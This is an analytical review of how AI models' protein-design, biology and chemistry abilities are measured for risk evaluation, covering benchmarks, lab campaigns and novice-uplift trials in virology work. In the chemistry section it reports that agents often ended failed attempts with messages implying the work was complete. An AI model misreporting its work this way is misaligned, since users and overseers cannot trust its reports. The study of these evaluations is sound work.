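OpenAI takes the opposite view of its own models. らぼまる's *OpenAI、GPT-6が専用モデルなしでタンパク質構造と配列を設計できると発表* (2026), a Japanese news report, quotes OpenAI as writing that its GPT-6 models' written reasoning and code suggest they use mathematics, physics, chemistry and biology "to reason about protein shapes". A model's written reasoning need not match the process that produced its answer, so this evidence is weaker than it may appear. OpenAI's claim also concerns designing proteins, whereas Ouyang's argument is about predicting how existing ones fold.

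Part of the disagreement depends on what counts as recall. A model could have memorised a particular protein, learned patterns that many related proteins share, or worked out a shape from physical principles. Tu's 56 new proteins rule out memorisation for those sequences and are consistent with learned patterns. The weak results in *Dream-Folding-Bench* for proteins without templates suggest that current agents are not good at working from physical principles. Specialist programs also memorise, and some of AlphaFold's successes on proteins that switch between two shapes are due to structures it saw in training.

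Whether a model relies on shared patterns or reasons from physics matters to evaluators because it predicts where the model's ability will fail. A model that relies on patterns should do well on proteins from large, well-sampled families and badly on proteins unlike anything in nature, while one that reasons from physics should show a much smaller drop in performance. Evaluators can therefore learn a good deal about a model's limits by testing it on harmless proteins at several distances from known ones, even if the mechanism remains disputed.

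### Design without sequence knowledge

GPT models gained little in Tu's test (2.4 points for GPT-6.2 Sol and 1.1 for GPT-6.2 Astra). But OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities*, published in the same month, reported that GPT-6 models can design protein structures and sequences using reasoning and code, and that laboratory tests found signs of binding to all five target proteins.

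A Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *OpenAI称GPT-6可独立设计蛋白质结构，实验成功率仍落后于专用模型* (2026), gives the results of the first experiment, in which GPT-6.2 designed the three-dimensional shapes of small proteins meant to attach to their targets. Specialist models then supplied the amino-acid sequences and selected candidates for the laboratory. Of 322 designs, 35 attached to their targets, a hit rate of 10.9%. The original 2023 paper on RFdiffusion, a specialist design program, reported 19%. OpenAI says that hit rates depend heavily on how strictly a team screens its designs and how it defines binding, so the two percentages may not measure the same thing.

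In the second experiment, the task was to write new sequences for parts of proteins that already bound their targets. For six nanobodies, which are small antibody-like proteins, 128 of 182 redesigned versions still bound (70%). For fragments of five therapeutic antibodies, 179 of 272 did (66%). These rates are much higher than in the first experiment, but starting from proteins that already bound also made the task much easier.

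凤凰网 objects that OpenAI's claim to need no specialised models holds only for the first half of the process, because specialist programs still handled sequences and screening. This is a good objection to the first experiment but a weaker one to the second, whose aim was to design the sequences. OpenAI concedes that its models still trail specialised models at predicting complete structures.

OpenAI also used MotifBench, a computer-only benchmark in which a model must design a protein around a given structural feature. An unreleased internal model succeeded with 43.7% of its designs, compared with 27.8% for RFdiffusion, while GPT-6.2 scored slightly below RFdiffusion. When OpenAI described an earlier model trained specially on proteins, it warned that computer-only tests of protein models are often of limited value because better scores may not make a model more useful in practice.

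Even with these reservations, a test of sequence knowledge would have been a misleading measure of what GPT-6.2 could do. An evaluator who used next-amino-acid prediction to measure general protein skill would have ranked it alongside models that may be unable to design proteins at all. Most evaluations group sequence knowledge, structure prediction and design together, but a model can be weak at sequence knowledge and still make progress on design, especially with help from other programs.

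### Tools that fill a valley

Anthropic's *How Claude is accelerating protein design and analytical chemistry* (August 2026) describes a larger laboratory campaign in which Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Mythos Preview designed minibinders, small proteins that attach to a chosen target. Many medicines also work by attaching to a target, so the task resembles an early stage of drug development. Claude produced working binders for 14 of the 15 targets that gave usable measurements.

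Opus 4.8 had little sequence knowledge of its own. It gained 7.7 points in Tu's test, less than a quarter of ProGen3-3B's gain. But it could run specialist programs that generate protein structures, write sequences for them and predict whether the results will bind, so it did not need to produce good sequences from memory. Claude decided which part of each target to aim at, which programs to use and which 30 designs to submit. Two outside laboratories then made and tested the designs without knowing which model or session had produced them.

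According to the technical report *Autonomous de novo protein binder design with Claude* (Shanehsazzadeh, 2026), 354 of 1,320 designs bound overall. The counts for each set-up below are calculated from the published percentages and totals.

| Model and set-up | Designs tested | Binders | Hit rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, many targets in one session | 390 | 104 | 26.7% |
| Opus 4.8, many targets in one session | 390 | 88 | 22.6% |
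| Mythos Preview, each target separately | 450 | 158 | 35.1% |
| Opus 4.8, two targets separately | 90 | 4 | 4.4% |

Anthropic puts the usual hit rate in such campaigns at 10–15%. The low figure in the last row comes from only two targets. Rates for single targets ranged from 0% to 90%, so comparing hit rates can be misleading without checking which targets they cover.

The first two rows give the fairest comparison between the models, since both worked on the same targets with the same time limit. Mythos Preview found 16 more binders than Opus 4.8. If every design were an independent trial, that difference would be about 1.3 standard errors, which could easily be chance. Anthropic regards Mythos Preview as the more capable model overall, but its advantage on this task was small at most when both had the same tools.

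The models' ranking reversed on one target, TNFα, a signalling protein that triggers inflammation. Several expert groups have struggled to design binders for it. Opus 4.8 succeeded and Mythos Preview did not. Anthropic says it does not know why, but that it is unsurprising for a less capable model to do better in specific areas. Opus 4.8 also had more chances, because the laboratories tested 90 of its designs for this target and 60 from Mythos Preview.

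Even with the tools, none of Claude's 90 designs for maltose-binding protein bound to it. This common laboratory reagent has a smooth surface that gives a binder little to hold. Claude did much better on RBX1, a human protein that helps cells break down other proteins. Of its 90 designs, 28 bound to RBX1, compared with 9 of 245 in an earlier open competition. When one laboratory measured them side by side, Claude's best design bound more than ten times as tightly as the competition's winning entry.

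### Where the skill lay

Critics accepted these measurements but disputed what they show about Claude. Horsman (2026), in *Claude Definitely Didn't Solve Protein Design. That's Kind of the Point*, argues that Claude organised programs that protein designers already use every day, and had not suddenly learned protein physics. Claude also had expert guidance from a prompt of about 30,000 tokens (the fragments of text that models process) on how to run a design campaign. Horsman guesses that only a couple of thousand people could have written it.

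The technical report supports much of this description. The prompt did not specify any sequence or where on a target to aim, but about a third of it was scientific guidance. The rest covered matters such as managing the computing budget, supervising other copies of the model and checking results. Anthropic's staff revised those parts over a series of trial campaigns until Claude could reliably keep working for a day or two. A person starting with a blank prompt might have got much worse results from the same model.

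Wilke (2026), in *Anthropic has not solved the peptide-binder design problem*, follows the biochemist Brandon Frenz in attributing the high hit rate mainly to ESMFold2, a program that Claude used to score its designs. The research organisation Biohub (2026) had released it only in May. The choice of ESMFold2 came from the prompt, not from Claude. Frenz also estimates that the campaign used about 100 times more computing power than necessary. According to Wilke, a user could spend $20,000 on Claude or less than $200 on running the right tools directly.

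Anthropic's preparatory work provides some evidence for Wilke's explanation. Shanehsazzadeh reports a comparison of scoring programs on 3,532 older designs, 391 of which were known to bind. The measure was average precision, which reaches 1 if a program ranks every binder above every failed design. AlphaFold 3 scored 0.55, ESMFold2 scored 0.61, and a combination of ESMFold2, a faster version of it and a third program scored 0.66. Claude was prompted to use a close variant of that combination in the campaign. This gave it a reasonably good way to tell which of its attempts were worth keeping, which the agents in *Dream-Folding-Bench* lacked.

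A better scoring program does not prove that Claude added little. Claude still chose binding sites, got the programs running, responded to failures and decided when to try again, working for one or two days at a time. The campaign had no control group. Anthropic could have given the same programs, scoring method and budget to a human expert, or to a simple script that followed the prompt mechanically. The difference in hit rates would have measured Claude's contribution. The usual rate of 10–15% is not an adequate control because it comes from other teams, which often used older tools.

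The answer matters most for risk evaluations that ask how much a model adds for a particular actor. A laboratory that already employs protein designers mainly saves time. Someone without that training might gain much more, and Horsman thinks competent use of these methods may no longer require five years of study. The campaign measured what a system prepared by experts could do with little supervision. Because experts wrote the prompt and chose the targets, it did not test what a beginner could do with Claude.

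How the credit is divided matters less when the question is about the combined system. Adaptyv Bio, one of the two laboratories that tested the designs, describes AI-driven biology as three layers: a general model that plans and coordinates, specialist models that predict and design, and automated laboratories that test the results. A weakness in the general model may not limit the whole system if the specialist models can make up for it. In that case, the general model's poor score would not establish a bottleneck unless the evaluator had also checked that no available tool could do the missing step.

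Tools only make up for a model's weakness in a subdomain when people can obtain and afford them. Shanehsazzadeh writes that open-source tools put campaigns like this within reach of any laboratory. But a month later, Anthropic's *How Claude is uplifting biomolecular modeling* (2026) stated that the campaign had taken more resources than the vast majority of protein designers have. The campaign had allowed up to $10,000 of computing per target. The same article reports that an internal Anthropic model had since made more than 30 open-source biology models about four times faster on average. If Frenz is right about the wasted computing, the cost could fall much further without any improvement in the general model.

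Some outside evaluators already test models on this broader kind of protein work. SecureBio, which evaluates biological risks from AI, describes a mid-2026 assessment in its *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*. OpenAI switched off its filters for hazardous biology questions for the assessment, and SecureBio found that the model excelled at tasks such as reproducing published biological AI tools and carrying out protein-design workflows. These tasks are closer to what a user could achieve in practice than written questions are, because they let the model use specialist software.

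Further training can improve a model's weak capability without any outside tool. Lu, Bau and Jin (2026), in *RumiFold*, trained a chat model to predict protein structures from its own internal states. The model was about as accurate as SimpleFold, a dedicated folding program, and could also answer questions about a protein's function in ordinary language. When Lu and colleagues intervened on the internal states that carried the folded structure, they found that the model used those states to predict function, so it had connected the new skill to its command of language. They released the code, data and trained models. A finding that an open-weight model predicts protein structures badly therefore applies only to the version tested, and anyone with suitable data and computing power may be able to train a better one.

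## Biology: written questions against laboratory work

Like protein work, the rest of biology involves separate skills. A biologist may have to recall a fact, read an unclear image, decide which experiment to run next, write out an exact DNA sequence or keep cells alive in a dish. These kinds of task occur in many topics, including genetics and immunology, so an evaluator who divides biology only by topic could test every topic and still miss large differences in ability.

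### Olympiad questions and research tasks

*FrontierScience* (Wang, Lin et al., 2026) tested nine models on olympiad questions and research tasks. Former medallists and coaches from international science olympiads wrote the olympiad questions, which each have one short answer. Research scientists wrote the research tasks, which are parts of larger research problems and should each take at least three to five hours. GPT-5.2, the best model overall, scored 77% on the olympiad questions and 25% on the research tasks. Developers have released much stronger models since then, so these figures are only a starting point.

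The gap is also a rough measure, because the two sets differ in more than the kind of work they test. Both cover biology, physics and chemistry, but the olympiad set leans towards physics and chemistry. Only 20 of the 60 public research tasks concern biology, and a score of 25% on 20 tasks has a standard error of almost ten percentage points. Olympiad answers are marked right or wrong, whereas research answers are scored out of ten and count as successes at seven or above. Wang and colleagues also discarded or rewrote questions that OpenAI's models answered well, which lowers the scores by an unknown amount.

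### Where LifeSciBench scores fall

*LifeSciBench*, by Liu, Ho and colleagues, is a larger benchmark that covers only the life sciences. It has 750 tasks written by 173 scientists with doctorates and industry experience. The tasks cover seven biological domains, such as genomics, and seven workflows, such as analysis, design and scientific communication. More than half of the tasks come with files, such as images, data tables or DNA sequences. Each task has its own marking scheme, with 25 criteria on average, and a model passes a task if it earns at least 70% of the points.

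GPT-Rosalind, OpenAI's specialist model for the life sciences, passed 36.1% of the 750 tasks, the highest rate among the five models tested. There were 171 tasks that no model passed. OpenAI's *Introducing LifeSciBench* (2026) gives GPT-Rosalind's results for groups of tasks, which overlap because the paper sorts the same tasks in several ways.

| Group of tasks | Pass rate |
|---|---|
| Scientific communication (only nine tasks) | 71.1% |
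| Translation (linking laboratory evidence to patients) | 57.7% |
| Text only | 45.1% |
| All tasks | 36.1% |
| Design, optimisation and prediction | 30.7% |
| Analysis | 30.3% |
| Tasks with files or web links | 28.1% |
| Answers that give a sequence or structure | 24.0% |
| Numerical answers | 14.8% |

The marking may explain some of the weakness in the last two rows, since one error can fail a numerical answer, while a written explanation can lose several points and still pass. OpenAI accepts this but argues that the failures still matter, because laboratories often need answers exact enough to use directly.

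The specialist model's advantage was uneven too. On a scale from 0 to 1, GPT-Rosalind scored 0.086 higher than GPT-5.5, a general model, on criteria about explaining mechanisms and 0.079 higher on designing experiments, but only 0.001 higher on generating constructs, which are engineered pieces of DNA. Its average improvement would therefore not have predicted its improvement on this skill.

The weaker models also led on some tasks. Gemini 3.1 Pro averaged six points below GPT-Rosalind but had the sole top score on 214 tasks. These wins were more common on some of the hard tasks that required exact outputs, where GPT-Rosalind had improved least.

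OpenAI built both the benchmark and the winning model, and each model had one chance to answer, with no follow-up. The scores are from June, and in October OpenAI published *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026) for a successor, so 36.1% is no longer a good estimate of what the best specialist model can do.

### Raw data and the next experiment

OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* introduced another benchmark, BioBasicsBench, in November 2026. Its 100 tasks require agents to interpret raw data from routine work in a wet lab, where scientists experiment on biological samples. OpenAI built it because older benchmarks use charts and images selected for scientific papers, which may leave out the failed experiments, ambiguous images and conflicting observations that scientists deal with every day. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra did better than the earlier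 GPT-5.6 Sol, but that models still fall short on some of this work.

Laboratory scientists must interpret results and then decide what to do next. *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026) took 20 decisions from the records of real drug-discovery and genomics laboratories. It gave each agent the evidence available at the time, withheld the laboratory's decision and marked the agent's proposal against it. GPT-6 Astra met 40.8% of the criteria and Claude Opus 5.5 met 40.5%, the best results among five agents. The agents interpreted earlier experiments well but rarely chose the right next one. A one-sentence hint showed that they had the necessary knowledge but had failed to use it.

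There were only twenty tasks, and each agent tried each task once. The 95% intervals for the two highest-scoring agents run from about 33% to 49%. Reilly and colleagues also made tasks harder if a model solved them too easily. An agent could lose marks for a sensible experiment that the laboratory did not choose.

*GeneBench-Pro*, a benchmark of long analyses in genomics and related fields, provides separate evidence of the same weakness. Models often noticed a warning sign in the data but did not change their analysis. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 16.0% and GPT-5.5 scored 12.0%.

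How much protection a model's poor experimental judgement offers depends on the user. If a one-sentence hint is enough to correct the model, a trained biologist can often supply it, while a novice may not notice the mistake. Poor judgement is therefore a more plausible bottleneck in a threat model about people with basic training than in one about a team of specialists. An evaluator could measure the difference by running the same tasks with and without hints.

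### Better than experts but below the pass mark

AISI's results seem to contradict these low scores. By 2025 the best models scored up to 60% higher than people with doctorates on its open-ended biology questions, and almost 90% higher on questions about what had gone wrong in an experiment. *LLMs outperform experts on challenging biology benchmarks* (Justen, 2025) reports that OpenAI's o3 did twice as well as expert virologists on difficult written questions.

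These percentages are relative to the experts' scores, so a model that does 60% better than their 38% in biology scores about 61%. GPT-Rosalind averaged 57.6% on LifeSciBench, counting partial credit. The questions differ, so the two scores do not measure the same ability, but they show that similar results can be reported very differently. A score of about 60% is far above the experts' on AISI's test, while a similar average on LifeSciBench meant passing little more than a third of the tasks.

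The pass mark accounts for much of that. LifeSciBench counts a task as passed only if the model earns at least 70% of the points, so a model that earned 69% on every task would pass none of them. On each of 109 tasks, GPT-Rosalind earned at least half of the points on average but passed in fewer than a fifth of its attempts.

AISI applies a lower standard to protocols, the step-by-step instructions for an experiment. It marks them out of ten, and a score below five means an essential component is missing. By this standard, models first wrote feasible protocols in late 2024, and AISI checked some of them in a laboratory. *BenchBench-Protocol* (2026) tests a different skill, adapting an existing protocol, using protocols from working scientists.

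The human comparisons also differ. AISI's experts answered the same questions as the models. Liu and colleagues asked 453 other experts whether the LifeSciBench tasks were realistic, and nearly all said they were, but compared the models only with one another and with the marking schemes. Without results from scientists working under the same conditions, a pass rate of 36.1% is hard to judge, since it would be impressive if they passed 25% and poor if they passed 90%.

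Models that outperform experts can also have uneven abilities. *ABC-Bench*, a biosecurity benchmark, has three tasks that combine biology with programming. Every agent tested beat the median expert on all three, but the agents did less well on a task that needed new reasoning than on those that drew on published knowledge. AISI found a weakness similar to the one in LifeSciBench. Models could retrieve DNA sequences from online databases but struggled to design a complete plasmid, a ring of DNA commonly used in genetic engineering, because they made mistakes such as joining the parts in the wrong order.

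### Trials with novices

These scores don't measure what a person could do with a model's help. Novices can gain a great deal from models on computer-based tasks. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) compared novices with and without access to several models. Those with access did better on seven of eight benchmarks, and beat experts on three of the four that had expert scores. But models working alone often did better than the novices they assisted, so the novices were not getting the full benefit of the models' ability.

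AISI found that non-experts who used a model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible virology protocol, compared with those who had only the internet (interval 2.8 to 7.9). For example, if 20% of the internet-only group had succeeded, this ratio would imply that about 54% of the group with a model did.

Gains were much smaller in the largest public trial of physical laboratory work. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. They randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and leading AI models without safety filters, and 76 to use the internet alone. Participants worked without human guidance in 39 four-hour sessions between June and August 2025, and had to find out which methods and materials to use.

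The five tasks together modelled a virology workflow that has both beneficial and harmful uses. The main outcome was whether a participant completed all three central tasks: cell culture, molecular cloning (joining and copying pieces of DNA) and virus production. Four participants with AI completed them (5.2%), compared with five without it (6.6%).

Nine successes are too few to show that AI made no difference. The 95% interval for the ratio of the two success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so AI could have cut the success rate by three-quarters or more than doubled it. Hong and colleagues therefore also pooled the results of all five tasks in a statistical model they had not planned in advance. They estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

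The results for individual tasks are more useful to an evaluator than the combined outcome. In cell culture, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group, and the AI group succeeded about six days sooner on average. The difference in success rates narrowly missed statistical significance. It was significant among people who attended at least 35 sessions (79.7% against 62.5%), but that comparison is weaker evidence because it excludes people who dropped out after random assignment.

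Cell culture depends heavily on following a procedure, and participants could get usable step-by-step instructions from the models. Cloning also required them to analyse sequences and choose specific pieces of DNA, which the models often got wrong. Participants with AI ordered materials sooner but were no more likely to order the right ones. Similarly, in LifeSciBench, models explained science much better than they produced exact sequences. A test of general biological knowledge would not have predicted which task AI would help with.

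### Wrong advice or unskilled hands

Some readers of the trial attributed the result to tacit knowledge, know-how that people gain only through practice. If that were the whole explanation, improving the written advice would make little difference. A November 2026 analysis by SecureBio and the research organisation RAND tested this explanation against participants' laboratory notebooks and their conversations with the models (Rodriguez, Mak, Admans and colleagues, *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*).

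In the cloning task, participants had to choose DNA and a method at the computer before doing the work by hand. According to the original analysis, 56 people in the AI group requested the right DNA but only 12 completed the task, which suggested that the other 44 failed at the manual stage. The notebooks showed that many of them had requested several pieces of DNA and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 of the 56 had used both the right DNA and a suitable method, so 27 of the 44 apparent manual failures had begun with a wrong choice.

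Among people who made the right choices, 12 out of 29 (41%) succeeded, compared with 12 out of 56 (21%) overall. The higher figure may overstate how well the whole group would have done with the right choices, since people who chose correctly may also have been more careful at the bench. Rodriguez and colleagues accept that those who chose wrongly might have failed anyway. Still, manual skill was clearly not the only bottleneck, and at least one other was a task that evaluators could have tested on a computer.

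They also found that models from 2026 no longer make several of the important mistakes and handle badly worded questions much better than the 2025 models did. The 2025 result depended partly on a weakness that has since shrunk, so it is weak evidence about current models. A new trial might find a larger benefit.

AISI gives a more positive account of its own internal studies, in which novices using a model succeeded at difficult laboratory tasks and those who used it more were more likely to succeed. But motivation could explain that link, since motivated people may ask more questions and work harder. Hong and colleagues found no clear link between heavier use and success in cell culture, though their estimate was too imprecise to rule one out.

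Machines can also take over some of the manual work. OpenAI's *GPT-5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) describes how GPT-5, connected to an automated laboratory at the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks, cut the cost of producing protein by 40% through repeated experiments. In three laboratory checks for *ABC-Bench*, a liquid-handling robot assembled DNA by following scripts written by a model. Neither result applies to a novice with an ordinary bench, but a lack of manual skill is much less of an obstacle for someone with access to this equipment.

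Developers have begun to test more of these stages separately. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes an OpenAI test in which the model estimates how likely an experiment is to support a hypothesis. The test uses 21 unpublished results from seven academics. Another test, by Sequitur Research, measures how much of a simulated laboratory workflow the model can carry out with harmless organisms. These tests come closer to experimental judgement than knowledge questions do, but a simulation cannot measure how well a person would do the physical work.

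## Chemistry and materials: different rankings in different branches

ChemBench, a set of more than 2,700 questions, was one of the main early chemistry tests for language models. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) note in *Crucible* that the strongest models outperform expert chemists on it, on average. But most of the questions are multiple choice, and *Assessing the Chemical Intelligence of Large Language Models* (2025) argues that a model can often answer them by eliminating the wrong options. Very different models also got similar scores on ChemBench. GPT-4o scored 61%, and o1, which OpenAI had trained to reason at length, scored 64%.

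Newer tests require a model to produce something others can check, such as a molecular structure or a complete data analysis. They also report results by branch, and a model's rank often changes between branches.

### Rankings by branch

*FrontierChallenge* (Su, Feng et al., 2026) tested twelve models on 97 scientific workflows in six fields. Each task gives an agent fixed data and a list of required outputs. In one analytical chemistry task, the agent receives an image of a chromatography plate with samples from five stages of a reaction. It has to measure the spots and work out how far the reaction had gone at each stage and when it was finished. It must then submit a script, five tables, an annotated image, plots and a report. The agent passes only if every required output is correct.

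The best two agents passed 20 of the 97 tasks. The table shows pass rates for five of the agents, overall and in two fields. Quantum chemistry calculates the properties of molecules from the behaviour of their electrons, and molecular dynamics simulates how atoms move over time.

| Agent | All 97 tasks | Quantum chemistry (20 tasks) | Molecular dynamics (16 tasks) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.6 | 20.6% | 60% | 38% |
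| GPT-5.6 Sol | 20.6% | 55% | 38% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 15.5% | 35% | 38% |
| Apodex 1.1, as a team of agents | 12.4% | 40% | 19% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 10.3% | 25% | 25% |

The Apodex team did better than Terra in quantum chemistry but passed half as many tasks in molecular dynamics. It passed none in materials characterisation, analytical chemistry or electrochemistry. DeepSeek V4 Pro, seventh overall, was the only model to pass any analytical chemistry tasks, and it passed one of 23.

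Sol and Terra are two versions of GPT-5.6. Sol passed five more tasks than Terra, and four of the five were in quantum chemistry. In molecular dynamics, both passed six tasks, and Terra had the higher average score, 93.7 out of 100 compared with Sol's 88.9. A reader who saw only the overall pass rates could conclude that Terra is weaker at science in general, but most of its deficit came from quantum chemistry.

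Small samples make some of these differences unreliable. Each agent tried each task once, and one molecular dynamics task accounts for about six percentage points, so Gemini leads the Apodex team there by a single task. *LabOPBench* (2026), a test of laboratory decisions, has the same problem in its rankings by instrument, where the leading model sometimes changes. MiniMax-M3 led on one type of mass spectrometry with 52.2%, ten points ahead of the next model, but on only 15 questions.

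*Crucible* reports a larger test of 14 models, mostly open-weight, on 1,078 chemistry tasks in six domains. GLM-5.3 had the best overall score, 0.545 out of 1, but the model that did best at optimising reactions ranked twelfth overall. In the 50 optimisation tasks, an agent chooses the conditions for a reaction, receives the yield that chemists measured under those conditions, and uses it to choose the next experiment. It scores 0 if it does no better than the expected result of random choice, and 1 if it finds the best conditions available. For example, if the expected yield from random choice is 60% and the best possible yield is 90%, an agent that reaches 75% scores 0.5.

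### High scores and few passes

In some fields of *FrontierChallenge*, agents came close to finishing many tasks but passed almost none. The best average score in analytical chemistry was 87.6 out of 100, and the best pass rate was 4%. In electrochemistry, the best average was 94.9, and no agent passed a task. A pass requires a score of at least 99.9, which in effect means meeting every requirement. The 0.1-point margin allows for small variations when an AI judge grades the same work three times.

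Two agents with the same average score can have different pass rates. Suppose there are ten tasks, each with 20 equally weighted requirements. One agent misses a single requirement on every task, so it averages 95 and passes none of them. Another completes five tasks perfectly and misses two requirements on each of the rest, so it also averages 95 but passes half the tasks.

Longer lists of requirements also lower the pass rate. An agent that meets each requirement 95% of the time, independently of the others, would pass 36% of tasks with 20 requirements but only 8% of tasks with 50. A field can therefore have a lower pass rate because its tasks have more requirements, even if the agent is just as good at the underlying science.

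Grading may also affect the results. Software checks some requirements, such as numerical results, and an AI judge assesses others. The judge found shortcomings in 97% of failed submissions in materials characterisation and 95% in analytical chemistry, but only 43% in quantum chemistry. The agents may have written worse reports in the first two fields, or the judge may have had more requirements to assess there. Su, Feng and colleagues accept that differences in tasks and graders explain part of the contrast, and warn against using the results to rank the difficulty of whole fields.

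Neither measure is enough for a risk evaluation. An agent that gets the chemistry right but forgets a plot fails the task, though its work may be almost as useful to a chemist as a complete submission. Another agent could score 95 despite making a mistake in the one number that everything else depends on. Evaluators who think a particular step is a bottleneck need to record whether the agent completed it.

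Users may also not notice that something is missing. In runs that used Claude Code, a common program for operating agents, about three-quarters of failed attempts ended with a message whose wording suggested the work was complete.

### Comparing biology with chemistry

Developers often assess chemical and biological risks together, but a model's standing can differ between the two subjects. In *FUSE*, Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave 12 commercial models 3,773 four-choice questions, about half in each subject and most on ordinary science. Eight models scored higher in biology than in chemistry, by 0.16 to 2.04 logits.

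A logit is a unit for expressing odds on a logarithmic scale. A 50% chance is 0 logits, a 73% chance is 1 and an 88% chance is 2, and each extra logit multiplies the odds by about 2.7. Item response theory, the method behind Epoch's capability index, places a model's ability θ and a question's difficulty b on this scale. Jin and colleagues also allow for guessing, since a model that knows nothing should still get a quarter of four-choice questions right:

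chance of a correct answer = 0.25 + 0.75 / (1 + e^(−(θ − b)))

A model whose ability equals the difficulty of a question has a 62.5% probability of answering it correctly. Raising its ability by 0.16 logits, the smallest of the eight gaps, increases that probability only to 65.5%. This gap is about the size of its own standard error and could easily be due to chance. The largest gap, 2.04 logits, would increase the probability to 91%, and it belongs to GPT-3.5 Turbo, a model from 2023.

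A gap between a model's biology and chemistry scores mainly shows where it stands relative to the other eleven models in each subject, so the result does not mean that most models know more biology than chemistry. Jin and colleagues set each question's difficulty by how often these same 12 models answered it correctly. If all the models do poorly on chemistry questions, the method rates the questions as difficult and does not lower the models' ability scores. Average ability is therefore close to zero in both subjects.

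Eleven of the 12 models, however, had higher raw accuracy in biology than in chemistry. Claude Opus 4 got 78.2% right in biology and 75.7% in chemistry, yet its estimated ability was 0.84 logits higher in chemistry. Both results are correct, but neither can identify a spike without human scores on the same questions.

A model's profile can also reverse between versions. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 0.77 logits in biology and −0.11 in chemistry. Six months later, Opus 4.8 scored −0.37 in biology and 1.11 in chemistry. The drop in biology may not reflect a loss of knowledge, because Jin and colleagues count an empty reply as a wrong answer and a safety filter can produce empty replies.

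### Models, questions or grading

Harder questions or stricter grading could fully explain why every model does worse in one branch than in another. They are a weaker explanation when two models swap places between branches, because both models faced the same questions and graders. The swap could still come from chance or from the way testers ran the models.

Branch names are a poor guide to what a test contains. *ScienceArena* (Zhao, Shi and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models on science olympiad papers. The models earned 86.6% of the available marks in analytical chemistry and spectroscopy, while agents passed almost none of the *FrontierChallenge* workflows in the same branch. The olympiad questions gave partial credit for written answers, whereas the workflows required a complete analysis with no errors, so the same model can do well on the first and fail the second.

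The olympiad models were much weaker in stereochemistry, which concerns the arrangement of atoms in space, scoring only 34.7% of the marks. Zhao and colleagues found that models often identified the right reaction but put parts of the molecule in the wrong places. This looks like a real weakness that many models share, although some of the categories contain few questions.

The way testers present a question can change which model comes first. On an International Chemistry Olympiad exam paper, GPT-5.5 beat Claude Opus 4.7 by 33.5 points to 31.2 out of 60 when each model had to solve a whole problem in one reply. When the models answered one part at a time, Opus 4.7 won by 41.7 to 34.0. An evaluator who tested only whole problems would have underestimated Opus 4.7 by about ten points.

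Scores also depend on the required form of the answer. Chemists often write a molecule as a line of text in a notation called SMILES. *ChemInsight* (Hu, Zou and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models, most of them now old, on 203 questions. Differences on the questions that required SMILES accounted for about 82% of the variation in overall scores. Models could usually predict the properties of a known compound, but translated common names into SMILES correctly only 29% to 57% of the time. Standard chemistry software does this translation almost perfectly, so a model with access to it might lose much of its apparent weakness in chemistry.

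A model can get a good score by using a shortcut. In *Beyond Benchmark Accuracy*, Su, Zeng and colleagues (2026) told models whether a molecule was active in a drug-discovery test, described a change to its structure and asked whether the new molecule was active. Claude Opus 4.8 was right every time the change didn't affect activity and wrong every time it did, so it had evidently repeated the answer for the original molecule. On a test where most changes didn't affect activity, this shortcut would have looked like a strength in predicting chemical properties.

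Newer models still share some weaknesses. *Can Language Models Build Molecules in Three Dimensions?* (Xu, Zou and colleagues, 2026) tested nine recent models on turning drawings of 300 molecules into three-dimensional structures. Success rates ranged from 26.3% to 85.0%, and all nine models did worse on molecules that contain a metal, by 11.2 percentage points on average. Molecules from research papers, mostly metal complexes, were the hardest group for every model. Drawings in research papers also follow more varied conventions, so the test cannot fully separate the difficulty of the chemistry from the difficulty of the drawings.

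Controlling for the type of question can reverse a result. *FrontierMat* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 330 multiple-choice problems from materials research. Some problems require a model to connect different scales, such as the arrangement of fibres in a material and the strength of a finished part. GPT-6 Astra scored higher on these (66.3%) than on the rest (45.5%), but more of them had only one correct option, which made them easier to answer. Among problems of the same format and origin, five general-purpose models scored 8.7 points lower on average on those that connected scales.

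### Specialised training

Testing different models on the same questions with the same grading shows more clearly which differences in scores come from the models. Chen and colleagues did this with Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, an open-weight model with 35 billion parameters. It scored 36.7% on FrontierMat, while GPT-6 Astra, the best general-purpose model tested, scored 53.7%. They then trained a version of Qwen3.5-35B-A3B on about 11 billion tokens, mostly from papers on materials, followed by 133,000 example tasks. The adapted model scored 55.4%.

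GPT-6 Astra's score has a 95% confidence interval of 48.9% to 58.4%, which is roughly how much the score might vary with a different set of similar problems. The adapted model's 55.4% falls inside that interval. This suggests that the two models performed at about the same level on these problems. A real difference of a few points in either direction would also fit the data, so the results do not show that the adapted model is better or that the two are exactly equal. The adapted model's gain of 18.7 points over the original Qwen model is much too large to attribute to the choice of problems.

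Two models' scores can differ by more than chance even when their intervals overlap. When both models answer the same problems, comparing them problem by problem can detect a smaller difference. GPT-6 Astra beat DeepSeek V4 Pro by 53.7% to 47.6%, a statistically significant difference even though intervals of that width would overlap. Chen and colleagues give no such comparison between GPT-6 Astra and the adapted model.

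Some of the gain may come from learning how to answer this kind of test. On 232 of the 330 problems, several options are correct and choosing any wrong option reduces the score to zero. Most general-purpose models often chose all the correct options but added a wrong one. GPT-6 Astra did so on 19% of these problems and the adapted model on 5%. The extra training raised the Qwen model's score by 22.2 points on these problems, which implies a gain of only about ten points on those with a single answer. The training data also included about 3,400 items in a matching format, but none of the test problems.

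The model did learn something that carried over to two materials benchmarks from other research groups. Its score rose by 8.6 points on MSQA and 14.0 on MatSciBench. But Chen and colleagues fully adapted only one large model, so it is uncertain how well the method would work elsewhere.

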